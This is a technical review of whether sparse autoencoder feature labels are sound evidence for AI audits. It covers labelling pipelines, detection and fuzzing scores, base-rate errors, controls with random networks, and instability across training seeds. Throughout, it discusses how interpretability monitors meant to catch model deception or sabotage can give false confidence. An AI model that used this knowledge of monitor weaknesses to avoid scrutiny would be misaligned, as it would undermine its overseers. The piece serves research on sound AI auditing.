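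3. Show these passages to the explainer, here Llama 3.1 70B, and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
4. Give the description to the judge with other passages, and check whether the judge can tell which ones activate the feature.

Writing labels for a million features this way costs about $200.

The choice of text affects which features fire at all. In one SAE with 131,000 features, 15% never fired on the 10 million tokens, compared with only 1% on text closer to its training data. Because the passages are short, Paulo and colleagues also expect the pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text. This is a problem for auditors, because whether a scenario is a test, or whether a statement is a lie, may depend on something thousands of tokens earlier.

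The explainer is also told to answer concisely and not to list possible interpretations, so a label looks equally definite whether the pattern was obvious or the explainer was guessing.

The label also depends on which 40 passages the explainer is shown. It tends to write a narrow label from only the strongest examples and a broad one from examples across the whole range of activations. Neither choice is always better. For one feature, the strongest examples led to a label about buffers that separate or protect things. Examples from the whole range led to a label that also covered "buff" and "Buffy", which raised the score on one test from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the strongest examples led to a clear label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. Examples from the whole range led to a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, hardly better than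 guessing.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues scored labels by simulation. The judge reads the label and predicts how strongly the neuron or feature will fire on each token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Suppose a feature's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 6, 0 and 2, and the judge predicts 0, 0, 8, 0 and 8. The correlation is 0.84, even though the judge predicted equal activations for the third and last tokens.

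Researchers usually ran simulation on passages that activate the feature strongly, sometimes with random passages mixed in. An overly broad label can easily score well on such passages. For example, a feature might fire on "stop" only when it follows "don't". If nearly every test passage contains "don't stop", the label "the word stop" scores as well as the correct one. Simulation is also expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that it costs at least $3,600 per 100,000 features with Llama 70B as the judge, compared with $600 to $700 for either of the two tests they propose instead.

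In detection, the judge sees a few unmarked passages and decides which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, the passages have marked tokens, and the judge decides whether the feature activates on those tokens. Paulo and colleagues scored each feature on 100 passages that activate it, spread evenly from weak to strong, and 100 that don't. Guessing gives 0.5 on both tests. The median label scored 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, while labels assigned to features at random scored 0.51 on both.

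The two scores can differ sharply. One label, which described verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The judge could confirm that marked verbs fitted the label, but the label was little use for judging unmarked passages because so many of them contain such verbs.

A good detection score doesn't guarantee an informative label either. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a score of 0.84 for the label "Structural elements in discourse, including speech attribution, prepositional phrases, and formal contextual markers". The example passage is a news sentence that quotes a politician. Presumably the judge relied on "speech attribution" and ignored the rest, since almost any passage has a prepositional phrase. An auditor who reads this label has no way to know which part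 the judge used.

The score of an individual feature is also very noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored about 250 features per experiment, changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They measured what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features; the rest was noise. When they drew a new random set of activating examples, this share was 0.18 for detection in one model and 0.07 in the other. For simulation it was about zero. It was somewhat higher for fuzzing (0.35 and 0.16), but fuzzing was the only test that also became unreliable when they reworded the labels.

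Average scores over many features stayed fairly stable, so the noise matters most to someone who cites a single feature, as auditors do. A detection score of 0.85 for one label may partly reflect luck. One remedy is to repeat the labeling and scoring, as *DECODE* (2026) does by collecting three independently written labels for each feature and computing three scores for each label.

### The base-rate problem

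Suppose a label lets the judge recognise 90% of the passages that activate a feature (its sensitivity) and correctly reject 90% of those that don't (its specificity). Suppose also that the feature fires on 1% of passages. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge would sort them like this:

| | Feature fires | Feature doesn't fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge predicts firing | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Judge predicts no firing | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
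| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 passages that the judge picks out are real firings, or about 8%. In general, with sensitivity s, specificity c and a base rate p (the share of passages that activate the feature), the share of picks that are real is:

s p / (s p + (1 − c)(1 − p))

A balanced sample hides this problem. With 100 passages of each kind, a judge using the same label picks 90 real firings and 10 false ones, so 90% of the picks are real. The detection score is 0.9 in both cases because it is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which don't depend on the base rate p.

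Balanced samples, with equal numbers of passages where the feature fires and where it doesn't, remain common. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), for instance, uses 20 of each. Balancing is practical because, if a feature fires on 1% of passages, a random sample would need about 10,000 passages to include 100 where it fires.

Many features are rarer than that. Paulo and colleagues note that most features fire on less than 0.1% of the data they used. If this means 0.1% of passages, fewer than 1% of the picks in the example would be real. If it means 0.1% of tokens, a feature could fire in up to about 3% of 32-token passages, and at 3%, 22% of the picks would be real.

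Small samples can't rule this problem out. If the judge makes no mistakes on 100 passages that don't activate the feature, its true error rate on such passages could still plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, if the feature activates on 1% of passages and the judge identifies 90% of them, only 23% of the passages it picks would activate the feature. Raising that share to 90% would require an error rate of about 0.1%, which takes thousands of non-activating passages to measure.

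Sensitivity and specificity here measure how well the label predicts when the feature fires, whereas earlier they measured how well the feature detects its concept. An auditor usually sees the feature fire and infers that the concept is present. The example supports that inference fairly well, because the label fits 90% of the passages where the feature fires and 10% of the others. Inferring that the concept is absent because the feature doesn't fire is much less reliable. The label fits about eleven times as many passages as the feature fires on, so the feature could easily stay inactive when the concept in its label is present.

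### Where do good scores come from?

The passages that don't activate the feature are usually chosen at random, which makes them easy to reject. Suppose a feature fires on "test" only when the passage is about software. Random passages rarely contain the word "test", so the labels "the word test" and "software tests" would get almost the same score. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using non-firing passages that activate a similar feature. For each feature, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds up to 50 passages where that feature is inactive but another with a similar decoder direction fires.

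McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, shows how often features share a label. In a public set of 722 features labelled by hand by experts, 82.1% had exactly the same label as at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". If several features with the same label fire on much the same text, the label will score well for all of them, and the score won't show whether it distinguishes any one of them from the others.

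These figures probably exaggerate the problem for an auditor who studies a single layer. The features come from two models and many layers, so repeats are likely, and a large share of the features concern a narrow area of grammar. Still, "the model used its deception feature" is a weak claim if forty features could have that label. McCann proposes a stricter test, in which the judge uses the label to distinguish passages that activate the feature from passages that activate a close neighbour instead. He estimates that this test would cost about 32 times as much as detection.

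Paulo and colleagues found that labels become less accurate as activations get weaker, and that labels written from the strongest examples lose the most accuracy. Scores based only on strong examples don't measure this decline. Anthropic's alarm system for Mythos Preview partly avoided the problem by flagging only unusually high activations. An auditor who counts every nonzero activation also relies on labels for weak activations, where they are less accurate.

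A score from web text may not carry over to the long conversations and tool calls of an audit. When van der Ben and colleagues changed the source of the test text, the stable share of variation in detection scores was only 0.15 in one model and 0.41 in the other. Some of this instability may be legitimate, since a feature for a topic in Wikipedia may rarely activate on computer code. But they also found instability between two collections of general web text, where specialisation is a less convincing explanation.

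### Labels based on what a feature does

All of these labels come from the text that activates a feature. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, looked at the feature's effect on the output instead. They used two methods:

- VocabProj applies the model's final step, which turns activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary, directly to the feature's decoder direction. The explainer then describes the tokens with the highest and lowest scores.
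- TokenChange holds the feature at a high activation while the model reads 32 random prompts. The explainer describes the tokens whose scores change most.

One of their examples shows why this helps. The feature activates on text about competition in business and finance, and it promotes tokens about war. Neither description is wrong, but only the combination suggests that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

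Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tested whether each label matched the feature's effect. They had the model write text while they amplified the feature, then while they amplified each of two random features. A judge had to pick the text that matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. For SAE features in the residual stream of the small model Gemma 2 2B, labels based on activating text passed 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for TokenChange. Labels based on activating text were better at describing which inputs activate the feature, and combinations of the methods generally did best on both tests.

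That is a modest improvement on an easy test. Even VocabProj labels failed more than 40% of the time against only two random alternatives.

The two kinds of label often disagree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both the input and output tests:

- 41% were similar.
- 23% described different aspects that made sense together.
- In 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label.
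- 13% had no clear relation.

The comparison left out labels that had failed a test, so disagreement is probably more common among ordinary features. Listing both what activates a feature and which words it promotes, as Anthropic does in the Sonnet 4.5 system card, therefore seems sensible.

Output methods can also find features that ordinary labelling misses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 "dead" features, which had never fired on the text used to label them, and wrote prompts from the tokens that these features promote or suppress. The prompts made 62% of the dead features in the residual stream fire, but only 9.1% of those in another layer type. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that scored just 0.6 on detection but makes the model produce words about reputation. A low score may therefore mean that the label was based on the text that activates the feature when it should have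 been based on the feature's effect on the output.

Labels with high scores can also be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the labels GPT-4 had given GPT-2's neurons. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and the paper found little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their labels suggested.

### Can a model learn to write better labels?

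The basic pipeline gives the explainer no feedback on the quality of its labels. *SAGE* (2025) has an AI agent test and revise its own labels, though the evaluation covered only ten features per layer. In 2026, researchers began to train explainers on this kind of feedback.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write a label from a feature's decoder direction, without seeing any example text. The model first learned to imitate labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. It then went through two more rounds of training. In each round, it wrote six candidate labels for each feature, and another model wrote four short texts to match each candidate. The researchers then trained the first model to prefer the candidate whose texts activated the feature most strongly over a plausible one whose texts activated it less.

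They tested the result on 300 new features per layer. One test measured how often a text written from the label raised the feature to more than half of its highest recorded activation. The other two were the input and output tests of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. These are the results for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Source of the label | Texts that activate the feature strongly | Input test passed | Output test passed |
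|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default (GPT-4o mini) | 33.9% | 49.0% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5 | 54.5% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 61.3% | 71.7% |
| SAEExplainer | 58.4% | 68.0% | 76.0% |

SAEExplainer scored highest on all three tests, but using a stronger model than the default gives most of the gain in the first column without any special training. Its lead over GPT-5 on the output test could also be due to chance (p = 0.058). More than 40% of the texts written from its labels still failed to activate the feature strongly, and 73% failed for one layer of the larger Gemma 2 27B.

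GPT-5 labelled one feature "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'", but a text full of such verbs didn't activate it at all. SAEExplainer labelled the same feature as film titles containing the word "Hates", and a list of invented titles activated it well beyond its recorded maximum. GPT-5's label probably seemed to fit the examples that activated the feature, since "hates" is also a verb of that kind.

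Because the training rewards only the highest activation a label can produce, a label can score well by describing the strongest trigger and leaving out everything else that activates the feature. He and colleagues saw signs of this when they varied the number of candidate labels. With more candidates, the texts activated the features more reliably, but the labels did worse on the output test. A label that is too narrow may mislead an auditor as much as one that is too broad.

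Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, also trained a model to write labels from decoder directions, but without the feedback step. The best version of the model agreed with Neuronpedia's labels for 52% to 81% of features, depending on how they chose the test set. They had already filtered out features with poor labels, and they caution that agreement doesn't show that either label is correct. The model learned from labels of the same kind, so it may have learned the same mistakes.

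### Scoring a feature without a label

When a label scores badly, it can be hard to tell whether the explainer did a poor job or the feature has no clear pattern. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this problem by leaving out the label. In their main test, intruder detection, a person or a language model sees five passages. Four activate the feature about equally strongly, and the task is to find the fifth, the intruder, which doesn't activate it. All five have highlighted tokens, which are random in the intruder. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

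Paulo and Belrose did the test themselves on 56 features from SmolLM2, a very small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% when the other passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features in much the same order (a correlation of 0.85), so a language model can probably do the test in place of people. A version that needs less computation, because it only compares numerical summaries of the passages, did much worse and was close to guessing except on the strongest activations.

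These results suggest that most of the features have a pattern people can recognise, though the sample is small and the judges were the researchers who designed the test. An auditor can also use the test to diagnose a bad label. If people find the intruder easily but the label scores poorly, a better label should be possible. If they can't find it, no description of the activating text is likely to help, although the feature may still have a clear effect on the model's output.

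In a variation, all five passages activated the feature, but the intruder did so at a different strength. When four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and the intruder from the weakest tenth, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. The intruder would be almost impossible to spot if features meant the same thing at every strength. For many features, then, the text that activates them weakly differs visibly from the text that activates them strongly, and a single label may describe only one of the two.

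## Would a meaningless feature earn an equally good label?

A detection score of 0.88 is well above the 0.5 that guessing gives, but that doesn't show that the feature reflects something the model has learned. To judge that, an auditor needs to compare the score with those the same pipeline gives to features that can't reflect anything learned, such as features from an untrained model.

Suppose an auditor thinks a feature is equally likely to be meaningful or meaningless, and then learns that its label scored above 0.85. If 90% of meaningful features and 10% of meaningless ones get labels that score that high, the probability that this one is meaningful rises from 50% to 90%. If 80% of meaningless features get such labels, it rises only to 53% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)). The auditor needs a control to tell which case applies.

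*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it images of people in social situations. Standard analyses at the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper argues that AI interpretability has a similar problem, because SAEs, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses about what the network computes.

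### Labels for networks that never learned anything

The largest test of this kind for SAE labels is *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2026). It used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained SAEs on the normal models and on three kinds of random ones:

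- the model at step 0, with the weights it had before training began
- the model with random numbers in place of all its weights except the embeddings, the table that turns each token into its initial vector
- the model with random embeddings as well.

They then had a language model label 100 features from each SAE, and scored the labels by detection and fuzzing. In many settings, the label scores and the usual measures of reconstruction were similar for the random and trained models. For the 410-million-parameter model, the label scores did not distinguish the random version from the trained one. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text made little difference.

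The labels of a plainly inadequate SAE also scored about as well as those of the standard SAEs. This SAE had only twice as many features as the model had dimensions, allowed four features to be active per token, and produced clearly worse reconstructions.

Heap and colleagues included a negative control whose features fired on a wide range of tokens. The labels for those features scored badly, so the scores do distinguish between some features. The random models differ from that control because they give a token the same vector every time it appears, even if the embeddings are random. The residual stream carries that vector forward, so a feature deep in a random network can still detect a word such as "tasks".

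Many of the random models' features seem to work this way. In one random version of the largest model, a feature fires on "Stark", whether the text is about Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions or Tony Stark. Its label describes nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something. Another feature fires on "Christian" in a sentence about Christian leaders and in two about Hans Christian Andersen. Its label mentions nouns "often related to religion or technology". The network had learned nothing, but someone searching for its concept of religion could easily have picked that feature.

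Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activations spread over different tokens. In the random models, features that fired on a wider variety of tokens tended to have worse labels. This relationship was weaker in the trained models, where some features fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. Such features are harder to dismiss as word detectors. The researchers also judged the trained models' features to be more complex and abstract, especially in later layers, but this difference mostly didn't show in the average label score.

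The paper's conclusion became more precise between versions. The first version appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which sounds like a criticism of SAEs. The title of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, criticizes the metrics instead. The revised paper claims only that high average scores don't show that SAEs capture anything extra from trained models, and explicitly does not claim that they fail to do so.

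### Where does the structure come from?

One explanation is that the random network inherits its structure from the text. Words and topics are themselves sparse, since any passage contains only a few of the many possible ones. Suppose the vector x that enters a layer is a sum of a few directions dᵢ with strengths zᵢ. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

W x = Σᵢ zᵢ (W dᵢ)

The directions have changed, but the strengths are the same and most are still zero. An SAE trained on the output can therefore find the same sparse pattern, although W contains no knowledge. This equation ignores the nonlinear steps in real layers, but Heap and colleagues found that the pattern remained after those steps in a small example with three features in two dimensions.

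Another possible explanation is that random networks make their inputs look sparser than they were. Heap and colleagues fed a random two-layer network either sparse synthetic data or Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. The two inputs differed greatly in how sparsely an SAE could represent them, but the outputs differed only slightly. They found some evidence for both explanations and left open which matters more.

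If the first explanation is right, a good label may describe the text but give an auditor little information about the model. A feature that fires on prompts about tests shows that information about tests has reached that layer. This can happen even in a random network, because the network can simply pass the word "test" along.

SAE researchers and their critics discussed the first version in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. Several replies accepted the results but blamed the scoring method. One argued that random networks have many single-token features, which are the easiest to label because a judge can easily predict where "activates on this token" will be true. Random and trained networks could then have similar average scores even if the trained ones have much richer features. The same participant said that an SAE on a random transformer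 would not contain, for example, a feature that tracks position in the text. Another participant was unsurprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model.

The thread also points out that this control was not new. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a random version of their one-layer model and found many single-token features, for words such as "span" and "nature". Other features fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code. Bricken and colleagues could not find sensible interpretations for these. They concluded that training creates richer structure in the activations than the text alone would.

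This defence seems largely right about SAEs, and the measurements of token spread support it, but it doesn't help an auditor who relies on the scores. If easy single-token features can raise a random network's average to the level of a trained one, the auditor can't tell from a high score alone which kind of feature received it.

### Does an SAE find the right features when someone knows the answer?

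Researchers can use a random model to test whether good labels require a trained model. The SAE might also divide a trained model's activations in the wrong way. Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic activations from features they had chosen.

Each synthetic activation has 100 numbers. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions to serve as the true features, and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained four SAE designs on these activations, giving each the correct number of features and the correct average number of active ones, which nobody could do for a real model. To measure recovery, they found the SAE feature with the highest cosine similarity to each true direction.

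In the simpler of two settings, every feature was equally common. Three of the designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true features. BatchTopK matched only three of the 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. It keeps a fixed number of active features for every sample, whereas BatchTopK only fixes the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think this stricter limit makes training less likely to settle on a different set of directions.

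In the more realistic setting, some features were active in about 6% of samples and others in about 0.0003%. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Almost all of the features those three recovered were among the most common.

Decent reconstruction is compatible with poor recovery because, with these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firing. An SAE that represents those features well and approximates the rest with whatever directions are available will still have a decent reconstruction score. This is a problem for audits because deception and sabotage are presumably rare in the text used to train SAEs.

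The synthetic data differ from real activations in two ways that could matter. First, they have 20 active features in 100 dimensions, which is about three times as dense as the roughly 160 in 2,304 dimensions that Korznikov and colleagues allowed in their main experiments on a real model. Second, the synthetic features fire independently, while real concepts tend to occur together. Korznikov and colleagues expect correlations to make recovery harder, and they repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark that includes them. There the average best match between true and learned directions was 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK, where 1 is perfect, and 0.31 to 0.50 for the other three SAE designs. Weak recovery therefore occurs on more than one synthetic dataset, but TopK's higher scores suggest that it doesn't apply to every SAE design.

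### Freezing parts of the SAE at random

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues took the opposite approach and built SAEs that should be bad. If the standard metrics measure whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, a properly trained SAE should beat these easily. They used three designs:

1. In the frozen decoder, every decoder direction is random and stays that way. Training can still adjust the encoder, and so can choose when each feature fires.
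2. In the frozen encoder, the encoder's weights are random, so each feature responds to an arbitrary direction in the activations. Training sets only how strong the response must be before the feature fires, and what the feature then adds to the reconstruction.
3. In the soft-frozen decoder, the decoder directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. That allows a turn of up to about 37 degrees.

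The third design came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of its training steps, one SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions had barely moved. Korznikov and colleagues suspected that much of an SAE's performance comes from small adjustments to a large random dictionary.

They trained all of these on activations from two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and compared them with ordinary SAEs. On the main measures, the random designs scored close to ordinary SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing.

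The interpretability score is a detection score on 100 passages. Half of them activate the feature, and the other half are random passages that are easy to reject. Labels from the random designs include "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", which would seem plausible in an audit report.

Sparse probing tests whether a single feature can detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. The researchers pick the feature whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, then train a simple classifier on it. The Gemma SAEs have 73,728 features. If one random feature in a thousand happened to track a concept moderately well, there would be about 74 to choose from. An auditor who searches a large dictionary for the feature that best separates honest from deceptive answers could likewise pick one that separates them by chance.

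Causal editing changes features and checks the effect on what the model writes. The researchers might take the activation for "Paris" and replace some of its feature values with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its inhabitants speak French. The score is the average of two measures, one for whether the intended fact changed and one for whether the other facts stayed the same.

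### How close were the random SAEs?

The headline figures come from different designs, and no single random SAE achieved all of them. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
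| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder comes closest to the ordinary SAE on probing. The soft-frozen decoder comes closest on causal editing and nearly matches the ordinary SAE on interpretability. The frozen encoder, whose features are activated by the most arbitrary text, does much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Whether a meaningless feature would earn an equally good label therefore depends on what "meaningless" means. Features with random triggers usually get worse labels, but a sizeable minority get labels that would pass for good ones.

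"Soft-frozen" features may be partly meaningful. Suppose a direction starts at a random vector r and training turns it towards a true feature f at right angles to r. It could reach 0.8 r + 0.6 f, which satisfies the 0.8 limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that there is practically no chance that any soft-frozen direction can match a given true feature exactly, but a partial match could be enough to detect a concept or edit a fact. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. Even at 0.95, a direction could have a similarity of 0.31 with a true feature, about 15 times the typical chance value.

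The causal editing scores also need a baseline of about 0.5, which is what an edit that does nothing should score, because it changes none of the intended facts and leaves all the others alone. Against that baseline, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is close to failure, and the ordinary SAE's 0.72 is a real success. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison at a later layer of Gemma and in Llama. All the scores there lie between 0.48 and 0.54, so the fact that the random designs again seem to match the ordinary SAEs mostly shows that none of the SAEs could edit facts well. One of the Llama SAEs had collapsed completely, explaining none of the variance and probing no better than chance, and it still scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the ordinary SAE.

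Across all layers and designs, ordinary SAEs were significantly better than random ones in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so some of the differences that weren't significant may be real but too small to detect. The word "match" in the paper's summary is therefore too strong for probing and causal editing. The gaps are still uncomfortably small for metrics that researchers have used as evidence that an SAE works. For example, a JumpReLU SAE with its decoder frozen in entirely random directions scored 0.70 on probing, the same as the ordinary JumpReLU SAE.

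### What follows for a single feature?

These controls show that the usual scores can't establish that an SAE's dictionary is good. They don't show that the dictionary is bad, let alone that every feature in it is meaningless. Two schools can have the same average exam result when the exam is too easy, even if one teaches far better.

Korznikov and colleagues themselves moved to this narrower conclusion. They ended their original abstract, from February 2026, by saying that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the version for the ICML 2026 conference, they conclude that current metrics are not enough to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features, and they describe the work as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs.

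The revised paper by Korznikov and colleagues still goes too far in suggesting that TopK's excellent recovery on synthetic data was an artefact of the simplified setup. Their evidence is that frozen versions of TopK also came close to the ordinary version on real activations. But if the metrics can't distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one, similar scores can't show that TopK's dictionary is bad. The experiment leaves open whether TopK recovers many of the true features of real models or very few.

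How much this weakens a feature as audit evidence depends on the claim it has to support. A label can truthfully describe what activates a feature even if the feature comes from a random network. The "tasks" detector in untrained Pythia does detect "tasks", and an encoder can still learn a sensible trigger when the decoder is frozen. So a good score can still be some evidence for specificity, subject to the problems with base rates and easy test passages. It is very weak evidence that the model learned the concept or uses it. The evidence is stronger for the Arabic feature of Bricken and colleagues, because ablation showed that the model depends on it. That evidence doesn't depend on the label score, so finding an equally good label in a random network would not undermine it.

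Korznikov and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a new SAE design should also train the three random versions, score them all on the same metrics over several training runs, and report how far the new design differs from the random versions on each metric. This would take little compute for small models, as each SAE in their study took about 12 hours on a single GPU. It would be harder for the largest models, where training even one SAE takes a lot of compute.

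### Random controls for interventions

An experiment that changes a feature and measures the effect still needs a control, because changing almost any feature will alter a model's output somewhat. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model*, presented at ICML 2026, shows how much a random comparison can change the result. Its model is a small network that forecasts implied volatility, a measure of how much investors expect a price to move, for a fund that tracks the US stock market. The researchers could specify in advance which financial quantities ought to matter.

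Using the standard SAE analysis, the researchers found five families of concepts, which reappeared when they retrained the SAE from different random starts. The families included the level of the market, interest rates and "moneyness", which is how far an option's agreed price lies from the current market price. Linear probes on the SAE's features also predicted four of the other quantities on new data, accounting for 27% to 49% of their variance.

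The researchers then tested the families by patching, which means replacing a feature's activation with another value and measuring how far the forecast moves. They did the same with other, randomly chosen features from the same SAE and took the ratio of the two effects. A ratio near 1 means that the supposedly important feature affects the forecast about as much as a random one.

Only moneyness passed the test. Patching its feature moved the forecast 4.49 times as much as patching random features did (p < 0.001). For each of the other four families, the effect was no larger than the random baseline. The SAE had encoded those quantities, but the test gave no evidence that the network relied on their features more than on random ones.

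The researchers also patched pairs of features and compared them with 300 random pairs. The combination of moneyness with an earlier value of the volatility skew, a measure of how volatility differs between options, beat the random pairs with p = 0.030. This result is less secure because five families make ten possible pairs, and if they tested all ten, at least one p-value that low would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time.

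A small forecasting network is very different from a language model, so the share of concepts that failed here is weak evidence of how many would fail in an audit. The method is easier to transfer than the result, and an auditor could compare a feature with a few hundred random ones rather than the ten that Anthropic used for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

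## Would a second SAE or a second sample give the same finding?

SAE training starts from random weights, so a team that trains two SAEs on the same model and the same text will get two different sets of features. A feature that beats random controls in one SAE may have no counterpart in the other. An auditor who compares honest and deceptive answers across 65,536 features will also find some that separate the two only by chance.

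### Do two training runs find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. Because the order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, they matched the features of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairs that maximized total cosine similarity. They did this once with the decoder directions and once with the encoder weights, which determine when a feature fires. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

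Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features, and two with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others. The features that fire most often tended to appear in all nine SAEs and the rarest in only one, which is a problem for auditors looking for rare concepts such as sabotage.

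Shared features had better label scores on average, but a good score doesn't guarantee that a feature will appear in another SAE. One label, about abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, scored 0.865 on detection. The closest available feature in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10, and its label described characters inside longer words.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found more agreement in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a match for each feature. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. About half of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Their test was easier, which explains some of the difference, because their SAEs were half the size of the Pythia ones and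 they compared only decoder directions.

Removing the unstable features also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features because they fired less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones. That is mildly reassuring for an auditor, whose features usually have more abstract labels.

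Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the test on a GPT-2 with random weights. Almost no features were stable across seeds, although labels could still score highly. Comparing features between seeds therefore reveals a failure that label scores don't detect.

### Why would the features differ?

One explanation is that the model uses a certain region of activation space, which can be divided up in several equally good ways. Suppose some information lies in a plane. Features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can combine to reach any point in that plane, and so can features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each feature is at least 60 degrees from every feature in the other set, so their cosine similarity never exceeds 0.5. Comparing the features one by one would show no matches, even though both sets cover the same plane.

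Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and those dimensions were similar from one seed to the next. They then built synthetic data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that shared a plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. This shows that the mechanism can cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in real models. Where it applies, the model may well represent something in the dimensions the unstable features occupy, but the particular features an SAE finds there, and their labels, depend partly on the seed.

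More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. The SAE's design made more difference:

| SAE design (GPT-2) | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |

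The older ReLU design is the most stable but has the worst reconstruction. Its stability doesn't show that its features are right, since several runs can learn the same wrong direction.

### Is there a correct list of features to find?

Even if every seed gave the same features, someone would still have to choose the size of the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). They argue that SAEs don't find such a set.

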